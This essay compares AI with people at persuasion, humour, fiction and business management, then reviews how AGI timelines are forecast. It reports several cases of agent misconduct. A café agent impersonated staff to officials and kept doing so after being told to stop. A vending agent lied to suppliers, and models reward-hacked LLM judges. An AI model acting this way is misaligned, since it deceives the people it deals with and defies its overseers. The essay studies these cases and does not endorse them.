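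The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and Claude increased them by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

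Most of this influence faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A few months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than their persuaders, that speech may differ from text, and that people may respond differently to someone they already know and trust.

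### Running a business for months

Managing a business requires remembering what happened last week, which persuading someone in a single conversation does not. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in real settings, put AI in charge of two small businesses in April 2026. Luna, an agent built on Claude, manages a gift shop in San Francisco. Mona, built on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm, where human baristas make the coffee and receive instructions through the messaging service Slack.

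Both agents could do much of the social work needed to open a business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona advertised for staff, interviewed applicants, turned down a candidate it judged underqualified and hired two baristas. Mona also sold one customer 300 free coffees to give away for $952, and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the name of the shop's AI manager 13 days after opening, lists a new book club and consignment deals with local artists, though this is the agent's account of its own work and so isn't neutral.

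Neither business has done well since. The café took about $4,700 in its first two weeks and, by Wiblin's figures, $10,378 in roughly its first two months, so takings fell from around $330 a day to around $125. Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that less than $5,000 of the café's budget of over $21,000 remained by May, though much of the money had gone on one-time costs. The café still made no profit in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the takings.

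The shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. In September a journalist from the news site SFGATE found no customers there, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* that the AI manager had fired an employee in August. The firing alone is not evidence of bad management, since human managers fire people too.

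It is hard to know how much of the loss the AI caused. A café that attracts visitors as a curiosity will lose many of them once the novelty wears off, whoever runs it. Andon Labs says the café is a controlled experiment for finding faults in AI agents, not a commercial venture, and Barmann sees no purpose in the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. Isolating the AI manager's effect would require giving a human manager the same premises, budget and odd business idea.

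### A simulated business and a village of agents

In Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its average final balance over five runs, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would finish with roughly $63,000. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 the leading models finished with around $10,000, compared with $1,000 a year earlier.

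Models thus earned about a sixth of the estimated human figure, but their earnings had risen tenfold in one year, and another year at that pace would take them past it. Neither number is a clean measure of business skill. The $63,000 is a calculation of what a good strategy could earn, and the best strategy is a peculiar one of bargaining suppliers down to almost nothing and selling only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of crisps. Wiblin adds that some recent models scored worse because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, so a lower score can reflect less ruthless play. His figures also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

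The AI Village gives groups of models open-ended projects in the real world, such as raising money or organising an event. Wiblin reports that the models raised $2,000 for charity, drew 23 people to a gathering in a San Francisco park, sold $200 of merchandise, recruited 39 volunteers for an experiment and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. That is little for more than a year of work, although the models and the set-up changed repeatedly and no human team attempted the same projects. Early models lost track of what they were doing, and people had to step in. By mid-2026 the models were much better but spent too much time planning and too little carrying out their plans.

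### Which failures were social?

The café's most famous mistakes involved stock. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny business, and placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours. In Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. She says Mona loses track of old orders once they drop out of the window. If she is right, these are memory failures, and making the agent check a stock list before every order might prevent many of them. Adding such a list and counting the remaining errors would test her explanation.

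Other mistakes look like unreliability or weak planning. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times in two weeks, and sent officials an invented floor plan with an application for outdoor seating. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. The exchange shows that the model knew little about a kitchen it could not see. Wiblin thinks that Luna, in San Francisco, handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. He similarly criticises the models in Vending-Bench 2 for not stopping to work out how the game rewards them.

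A smaller group of failures involves people directly. Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is a serious breach of workplace manners in Sweden. One of its emergency orders arrived at five in the morning, so a barista had to come in on his day off. The problem began as a planning failure, but a considerate manager would have seen the burden on him and might have done without the delivery. Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing authority under the name of an Andon Labs employee. After being told to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name.

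Mona's reason for the impersonation was that officials would answer a person faster than a machine, and this prediction may well have been right. Its failures were that it was willing to deceive people and that it ignored or forgot an instruction. A better understanding of people would not necessarily fix either problem. The same is true of an earlier vending-machine trial that Associated Press describes, in which the agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain bargaining power. It also promised customers refunds that it never paid, which could have been dishonesty or forgetfulness.

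Gullibility is the best example of a real social weakness. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters talked another AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. A shopkeeper has to notice when a friendly customer is exploiting them. Having an AI persuade strangers doesn't test this skill, because the AI is always the one applying pressure. But we have only one such episode, with no date or model given, so we can't tell whether current systems are still so easy to exploit.

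The division matters for forecasting because a fault in memory or planning can affect any long project. An agent that loses track of which napkins it has ordered may also lose track of which experiments it has run. If most of the café's failures have such causes, they are weak evidence about social skill and stronger evidence about whether AI can run long projects, including research. But nobody has published a count of the failures by cause, and newspapers probably report the funniest failures rather than the most expensive ones.

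### GPT-6.2 Astra and what the user wanted

Working with people also requires understanding what they are asking for. In late November 2026, many users thought OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than its predecessors at difficult problems but worse at this. Zvi thought it had very high intelligence and very low wisdom. In his view, it has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants, a weakness he had thought models no longer had, and it often expands a task beyond what anyone asked for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company needed to do more to make its models "nice to work with".

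The 30 staff of Every, a media company, tried Astra on their own work before its release, and the company gave it an unusually poor review. None of the team members who tried it switched to it. They called it a step back for writing, found its designs competent but unvaried, and complained that it stopped too early when building software. Yet Astra was also the first model to score 100% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, although it scored only 70.3% under the benchmark's standard set-up. One user reported that it had finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with another model.

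Zvi's collection of reactions can reveal problems but not how common they are. His respondents are heavy users with strong opinions, and they disagree. One finds Astra much better than Claude at writing clearly, which is hard to reconcile with Every's verdict unless clear explanation and engaging prose are different skills. Several use Astra only as an assistant to another model, which gives it well-defined tasks and keeps it on track. However, Astra scored 37.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 9.3% on the tasks in the GDPx benchmark that test what the research firm SemiAnalysis calls alignment. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance cases in which Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

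If the majority are right that Astra misreads its users, the weakness would belong to one company's model and its training, because the same people often found rival models of the same period easier to work with. It would be little evidence of a limit on language models in general. But it would show that a gap can reopen after it seems to have closed, and that a model can get better at mathematics without getting better at understanding what people want.

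### Gaps that have closed, remain or lack a test

Creative and social work is too broad for a single answer, so the table separates kinds of work by how AI compares with people and how recent the evidence is.

| Kind of work | AI compared with people | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| A page of literary imitation, prompted | Behind for expert readers; slightly ahead on quality for general readers | Models of 2024 |
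| A page of literary imitation, fine-tuned | Slightly ahead on quality for expert readers; well ahead on style | GPT-4o |
| Choices of plot and character | Different from people's; quality not compared | Five models in a study of April 2026 |
| Novels written alone; an original voice | No blind comparison | None |
| Persuading a stranger by text | Ahead of experts | Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
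| A simulated year in business | About a sixth of an estimated good result | Leading models of mid-2026 |
| Running a real shop or café | Losing money; no matched human manager | Agents built on Claude and Gemini, 2026 |
| Persuasion by voice or in person; keeping someone's trust for months | No comparison | None |

The two gaps that closed, in imitation after fine-tuning and in persuasion by text, both involve short tasks with clear instructions. The imitation gap closed only after researchers fine-tuned the model instead of just prompting it. A forecaster who had seen only the prompted passages in 2025 might have concluded that language models could not write literary prose, even though the same model, once fine-tuned, could already produce prose that experts liked at least as much as that of trained writers.

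The remaining gaps can't yet be called persistent, because that requires comparing several generations of models with a human standard. For prompted fiction, there is a human standard but only one generation of models. The real businesses have neither a human standard nor a clear record across generations. Vending-Bench 2 comes closest to showing a persistent gap, since models stayed well below the estimated human result even as their scores rose tenfold in a year. But its scores depend on planning and willingness to bargain ruthlessly as well as on skill with people. A better test of social work would keep the same agent dealing with the same customers and colleagues for months, give it reliable records so that memory was not the problem, and give a human manager the same job.

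## Why do these gaps persist while coding and mathematics advance?

Whether the remaining gaps will last depends on what causes them. Researchers and commentators offer four main explanations, and each implies a different forecast.

| Explanation | Why AI lags | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Nobody can score jokes, novels or management quickly and reliably | Training aimed at the skill, once developers have a decent substitute for automatic checks; possibly soon |
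| Side effects | Training makes output typical, and tokenisation hides the sound of words | A change of method, perhaps only a different prompt |
| Priorities | Laboratories have worked on coding instead | Money and staff, whenever a laboratory decides to spend them |
| Missing ability | Models lack something general, such as a good understanding of other minds | A new advance, at an unknown date |

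The causes can combine, and weak jokes need not have the same cause as a badly run café.

### Slow and noisy feedback

RLVR starts with a problem whose answer a program can check. The model attempts the problem several times, and the program scores each attempt. The simplest rule, which *Writing-Zero* (2025) sets out, awards 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A common version of the method then compares each score with the average for the group:

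advantage = attempt's score − average score.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is −0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1.5 and each failure −0.5. Training makes every step of the successful attempts more likely and every step of the failures less likely. Some steps in a successful attempt are useless, but over thousands of problems useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so the model improves without anyone explaining what it did right. When all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

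Wiblin reports that, according to METR and many others, the density of such feedback seems to be the best single predictor of where AI will advance fastest. No program can score a joke, and human ratings are expensive and noisy. If a rater's scores correlate with the audience's taste at r, training needs roughly 1/r² times as many attempts as it would with perfect scores. That is four times as many at r = 0.5 and 25 times at r = 0.2, which is about the correlation between the models' ratings and people's in the Oogiri study.

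More attempts help only with random errors. An LLM judge tends to make the same errors every time, and training can exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short stories that scored well on a fixed rubric. The scores climbed almost to the maximum, but the stories' win rate against the original model's levelled off early, at 55% to 65%. Some of the trained model's stories repeated phrases or contained stray non-English text. When training rewarded a single quality, such as a coherent plot, that quality kept improving, but the stories as a whole peaked after about 100 training steps and then got worse.

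AI judges are also least reliable where people disagree, and people disagree about jokes more than about most writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers to open-ended requests. LLM judges and reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) matched these ratings less closely when the raters disagreed with each other.

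Models are hard to train in management mainly because feedback is slow. A café produces one profit figure a year, while a model that takes ten minutes over a maths problem could collect more than 50,000 scores in that time. The profit also depends on thousands of decisions, and on the weather and the neighbours, so it is little help in working out which decisions were good. Nobody can open the same café several times and compare the results. A simulation is much faster, but a model trained in one may learn its quirks, such as the family-sized crisps in Vending-Bench 2.

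Persuasion does not fit this explanation well. No program can check whether an argument has changed someone's mind, yet AI systems out-argued champion debaters, largely by producing facts very quickly. A skill that can't be checked automatically may therefore still advance when it relies on skills AI already has.

### Side effects of training

Laboratories turn a base model, which has only learnt to predict text, into a helpful assistant through further training, including preference training. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers that a base model is already likely to produce, even over equally correct alternatives. Researchers call this typicality bias. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove it, because the ratings accurately record what people prefer.

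A small bias like this can greatly narrow a model's output. Suppose a base model knows three equally good ways to end a story and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If training rewards familiarity in proportion to the logarithm of these probabilities, it in effect raises each one to a power greater than 1 and rescales them to add up to 100%. With a power of 4, the shares become 87%, 11% and 2%. Someone reading a single story wouldn't notice the change, but about 87 of every hundred stories would end the same way. The effect should be worse for jokes, since even a single joke needs some surprise.

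Model output does look repetitive. Jiang and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82.

Those figures exaggerate the problem, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, which raises their similarity score even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. In a new test, 15 more recent models wrote 750 metaphors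 about time, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared it to a river. But neither study asked people to write metaphors, and people may often choose rivers too. The *StoryScope* comparison did include human authors, whose stories were more unusual than the models', though it can't show which stage of training caused the difference.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training causes the loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu, who attributes it to preference training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites another study that found much of the loss earlier, when models learn to imitate example answers. Many models write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traces this habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in the data used for its later training, which suggests that better examples might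 remove it.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* also found that later training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its taste in writing. So the model may still recognise less predictable prose as good even though it seldom writes any. Users can recover some variety with prompts alone. In verbalized sampling, for example, they ask the model for several answers with a probability for each, then pick among them at random (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *CreativityNeuro* (2026) instead adjusts the model's internal weights. In a word-listing test of creativity, each model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output before the adjustment and about 10 percentage points less after it. But more varied output isn't necessarily better, and neither result shows that readers would enjoy it more.

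### Base models and puns

The idea that training made AI worse at humour dates from the first large language models. In June 2020 Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, experimented with GPT-3, a base model, and judged its samples witty and close to human quality. Gwern later argued that preference training had badly damaged this ability to write satire and made models rely on memorised jokes.

Gwern blamed weak puns on tokenisation, the step before training in which software splits text into chunks, called tokens, and gives each a number. The model therefore never receives letters or sounds. "Flour" and "flower" become unrelated numbers, and the model can learn that they sound alike only from text that reveals it, such as rhymes. If the model can't detect the shared sound, it can't distinguish a pun from a setup followed by a random remark, so it learns to write random remarks or repeats a pun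 it has memorised.

Tokenisation can explain only failures at humour that depends on sound. It has little to do with the Oogiri answers about coupons and funeral directors, or with flat prose. Even for puns it was only a partial handicap, since Gwern's own 2020 page lists Tom Swifties, puns about how somebody speaks, among the forms GPT-3 could handle.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that AI models lost a talent for humour, because he thinks they "have never been funny". He points out that in a celebrated GPT-3 piece about a man who supervises a bottomless pit, the person writing the prompt supplied both the setup and the punchline. The samples from 2020 can't settle the question, because people picked the best ones to share. A fair test would have strangers rate unselected jokes from a base model and its trained successor.

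The fiction experiments are better evidence that ordinary training hides ability, since cheap fine-tuning was enough to make experts prefer GPT-4o's passages to those of trained writers. That is hard to explain if the model lacked a general ability needed to write a good page.

### What laboratories choose to work on

Goedecke also thinks that laboratories could probably train a model to be funny by using raters who share the desired sense of humour, but that they haven't made this a priority. Wiblin gives three reasons why they have prioritised coding: training works well on it, companies will pay for AI that does programmers' work because programmers are expensive, and better coding speeds up the laboratories' own research.

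AI can improve abruptly at a skill when laboratories concentrate on it. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop", but two months later he thought they were transforming his profession. If laboratories put the same effort into comedy or management, and it worked as well, a gap that had lasted for years could close within one or two model generations, and forecasters would get little warning from the earlier trend.

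But coding had both money and automatic checks, so its progress doesn't show what money alone would do. The two causes are hard to separate because laboratories invested in coding partly for its good feedback. Laboratories can pay for human ratings, which may be enough for jokes or short stories. For management, they can pay for simulations and more cafés, but a year-long test would still take a year.

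### A missing general ability

The least optimistic explanation is that AI lacks an ability these skills all require, so better feedback and more money would produce only small improvements. One possibility is the ability to model other minds. A comedian has to anticipate what listeners will expect, and a good manager foresees that a barista will resent a 5 a.m. delivery. The Oogiri results fit this explanation better than they fit typicality bias, because the best model's answers fell short in relatability more than in novelty. AI's success at persuasion is evidence against it, though persuasion may require little understanding of the particular listener.

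Models may also lag because they learn less well than people from a few examples. A new café manager learns from one bad week, but a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it must rely on notes or on whatever remains in its context window. This could explain some of the failures over months, but similar predictions about coding agents were wrong. In 2025 many people argued that agents would need continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) or another major design change. Agents became useful that winter without visible progress on either, and Wiblin knows of no better explanation than more computing power, data and reinforcement learning.

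Original insight has a similar problem. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. According to Wiblin, it listed possible approaches and tried them until one worked, using ideas already in the mathematical literature. Search may therefore substitute for insight when a model can check whether each step is valid. A comedian can't check a joke this way before performing it, so this kind of success may not extend to humour.

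This explanation is hard to refute, because after each success its supporters can name a different missing ability. The strongest evidence for it would be the failure of a large, well-funded attempt to train one of these skills with plenty of good human feedback. The published attempts are much smaller.

### Training humour and fiction directly

To build HumorGen, Ajayi and Mitra had two larger models write jokes in six personas: a neurotic, a cynic, an observer, a wordsmith, an optimist and an absurdist. The models wrote four jokes in each persona for each of 1,200 prompts, mostly news headlines and pairs of words. An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, compared the 24 jokes for each prompt, and Ajayi and Mitra trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the best ten. They used ten jokes instead of one to try to preserve different styles.

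On 400 new prompts of eight kinds, the same judge ranked HumorGen third of fifteen, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its 69-point lead over Gemini means it would win about 60% of their direct comparisons. Further preference training produced no measurable improvement. Training on the larger models' reasoning as well as their jokes usually lowered the rating, apparently because the jokes began to include their own explanations. Additional training on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli lowered the rating from 1,084 to 653, which implies that the new version would beat the old one only about 8% of the time.

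Ajayi and Mitra conclude that well-chosen data matter more than the training algorithm. They suggest that the comedian's jokes suited live delivery rather than reading. However, the judge, Llama, had also selected HumorGen's original training jokes, so the fall may show only that a comedian's style differs from what Llama prefers. The human check is too small to tell which explanation is right, so HumorGen doesn't show that targeted training makes a model funnier to people.

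The evidence for fiction is better. After fixed rubrics failed, Motwani and colleagues started with one criterion and added another every 100 training steps, always giving the newest criterion half the total weight, so that the target changed before the model could learn to exploit it. They also had a frozen copy of the original model compare stories in pairs instead of scoring each one. The stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and three professional annotators, who each judged 500 pairs, preferred them to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

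All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of pairs, far more often than HumorGen's raters did. Some of the difference must arise because the paired stories differed more in quality than the paired jokes. People may also agree more about stories than about jokes, which would make it easier to train models to write stories.

The improvement was large for such a small model, but the trained model still usually lost to Qwen3-14B, which is over three times its size and had none of this training. Its win rate against Qwen3-14B, as judged by GPT-5.2, rose from 1.8% to 27.9%. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing pairs, since a version without the changing rubric won 69.6% of its comparisons with the original model, against 73.9% for the full method. The study had no human-written stories, so it doesn't show how close the method could bring a leading model to professional writers.

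For short fiction, these results favour the explanations under which better training would close the gap. They don't show which explanation is right for humour, and neither study tested management.

### Does training on verifiable tasks improve other skills?

Humour and management skills might improve as a by-product of training in mathematics and code, even if nobody trains them directly. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in different ways. Some copies practised maths problems whose answers were checked automatically. Others answered open-ended chat requests, and a reward model scored their answers. Each stage of training used 5,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of maths problems each version solved, and its win rates against reference models on two chat tests scored by an LLM judge.

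| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths with automatic checks | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Training on mathematics improved AlpacaEval 2 scores 45% as much as chat training did, and Arena-Hard scores 71% as much. This spillover is substantial but seems to have a ceiling. An earlier model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. If leading models behave the same way, further progress in mathematics would do little for open-ended skills.

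Spillover may also be smaller than the table suggests. The base model had not yet learnt to behave as an assistant, so part of its early improvement may have come from learning to give complete, orderly answers, which leading models already do. Maths training after chat training lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points, which recalls the complaint that models write worse as they get better at mathematics. But the Arena-Hard score didn't fall, and neither score changed much when the later training used questions from many subjects instead.

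The experiment covers only small models and ordinary chat, not jokes, stories or businesses. Other evidence is mixed. Training in scientific and mathematical reasoning helped models explain and rate cartoon captions, but HumorGen's reasoning traces didn't reliably help it write jokes. GPT-6.2 Astra improved at hard problems, while many users found it worse at working out what they wanted. A laboratory could test spillover much more directly by having people blindly rate jokes and stories from a leading model before and after its training on verifiable tasks.

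Training on open-ended work may also improve mathematics. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, chat training improved mathematical performance almost as much as maths training did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. If that holds for much larger models, even a laboratory that cares only about mathematics and code would have a reason to train on open-ended work.

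## How are AI timelines forecast, and where do creative and social skills enter?

A gap in humour or social skill can change a forecast only if the method considers such skills, and the best-known methods mostly don't. Some forecasters extend a trend in AI test scores, and others model how quickly AI will take over AI research. Expert surveys and job-by-job studies are more likely to account for creative and social skills. The most famous job-by-job study dates from 2013, so we can now check its judgements about those skills.

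### Extending a trend in test scores

METR's time horizon is the most influential trend. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each AI model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time t that a person needs:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b).

Here b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest reported horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that this means the model could do about half of the programming tasks that take an expert new to the project five hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for five hours on any task. METR (2026) enlarged the task set that month and re-estimated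 the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates were within the earlier margins of error.

Forecasters use the horizon to estimate a date for AGI by choosing a task length that would amount to AGI and extending the trend until it reaches that length. METR's older estimate was that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and infers a median of three years to AGI, although it expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets.

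If AGI requires a time horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, AI would need 415 times Opus 4.5's horizon. Starting from January 2026, tenfold growth a year would reach that in the summer of 2028, and a seven-month doubling time would reach it in early 2031. If one working month is enough, the dates become mid-2027 and the end of 2028. The choice of target matters about as much as the growth rate, and the data can't show which target is right. The calculation doesn't include humour, prose or dealing with people, so the forecast would be the same even if AI stopped improving at all three.

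The growth rate is less steady than it looks on the plot. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily beyond that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes this easier range will overstate how fast ability was growing.

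The larger uncertainty is whether a trend in software is a good guide to progress in other work. METR has begun to test this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some of the new tasks call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are more like judging a joke than fixing a bug, since no program can check the answer. But "useful to METR" is a pass mark, so models could improve a great deal before any of them passed, as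 with Epoch's test of its own staff's work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks overestimate progress, because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. He cites figures from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. The OpenAI figures are better evidence about messy work than any benchmark, but they cover four months at one company. Employees may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

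The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a broader trend than METR's, because it draws on many benchmarks. It assumes that each model has a single ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

Epoch fits all of these numbers at once to place models with different test results on one scale. In January 2026 the best score was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, roughly on that trend.

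Adding a humour benchmark would probably make little difference to the index. If joke-writing advances separately from mathematics and coding, scores on a joke test would rise only weakly with the ability that the other tests share. The fit would then give the joke test a shallow slope, so it would have little influence on any model's rating. The more separately a skill advances from the others, the less a gap in it would affect the index. In November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, and Hong found both below the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

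### Modelling the automation of AI research

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, models the path to AGI in stages rather than extending a single trend. It first estimates when AI will automate coding, then when AI will automate research taste, and then how fast AI research would go if AI did all of it.

The coding milestone is an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate when it will arrive in three ways. The first uses METR's time horizon, which they now trust less because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second uses the leading AI company's revenue. The third, which they give the most weight, uses coding uplift,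 the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the simplest version of their model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)).

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that the target was an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

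The formula's inputs are uncertain. AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because developers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April gave an average answer of 4. If the true uplift in August was 1.2 instead of 2, the formula gives a date almost a year later.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo counts as some reason for confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously steered towards the answers they expected. None of the methods directly measures humour, writing or social skill.

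These skills could still affect the model indirectly. Companies pay for AI that answers customers and drafts documents as well as AI that codes, so poor social skills would reduce revenue and delay the revenue-based date. Brendan Halstead also suspects that "epistemics and alignment" could become the bottleneck for automated coding. He means that models might be technically able to do the work but have unreliable judgement, or be too inclined to do something other than what people wanted. Users made similar complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra. Such problems already reduce the uplift that engineers report, so the trend partly includes them, but it will slow if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill.

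Research taste is the nearest thing to creativity in the model, which has separate parameters for it. One describes how quickly AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and another how much more progress a researcher with the best taste makes than one with average taste. In August, after seeing early results from a new test of research taste, Eli Lifland raised his estimate of the first from 2.1 to 2.3 and of the second from 3.7 to 4. If AI proved persistently bad at choosing experiments, both the date of full research automation and the speed of progress after it would change. A lack of humour would change them only if it were a symptom of poor research taste.

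The model's later milestones include comedy, because the group defines "top-expert-dominating AI" as AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But the model calculates the date of this milestone from the speed of AI research, and assumes that fast enough research will close whatever gaps remain. Someone who thinks that humour needs years of slow human feedback would have to reject that assumption, because the model has no parameter for such a delay.

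In November the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. After sending four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated on 5 November that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress in the group, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that the forecast should be earlier but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below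 50%.

Creative and social skills had almost no part in this revision. METR measured Anthropic's pace by scores on well-specified tests, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it as commercially sensitive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much.

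### Asking experts

Surveys can cover skills that no benchmark measures, since a respondent can give a date for anything. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about dozens of milestones, including whether AI could write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. According to TIME (2024), they gave most of the milestones, including this one, better than even odds of being reached within ten years. The best-seller milestone is useful because buyers, rather than AI researchers, decide the result. It is still an imperfect test of literary skill, since a novel can sell because it is a curiosity or heavily promoted.

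The survey's broader questions set a much higher standard. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines working without help would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable by 2116.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Comedy writing and management presumably count, so a lasting gap in either would by itself delay AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts' forecasts therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (50% of 80%).

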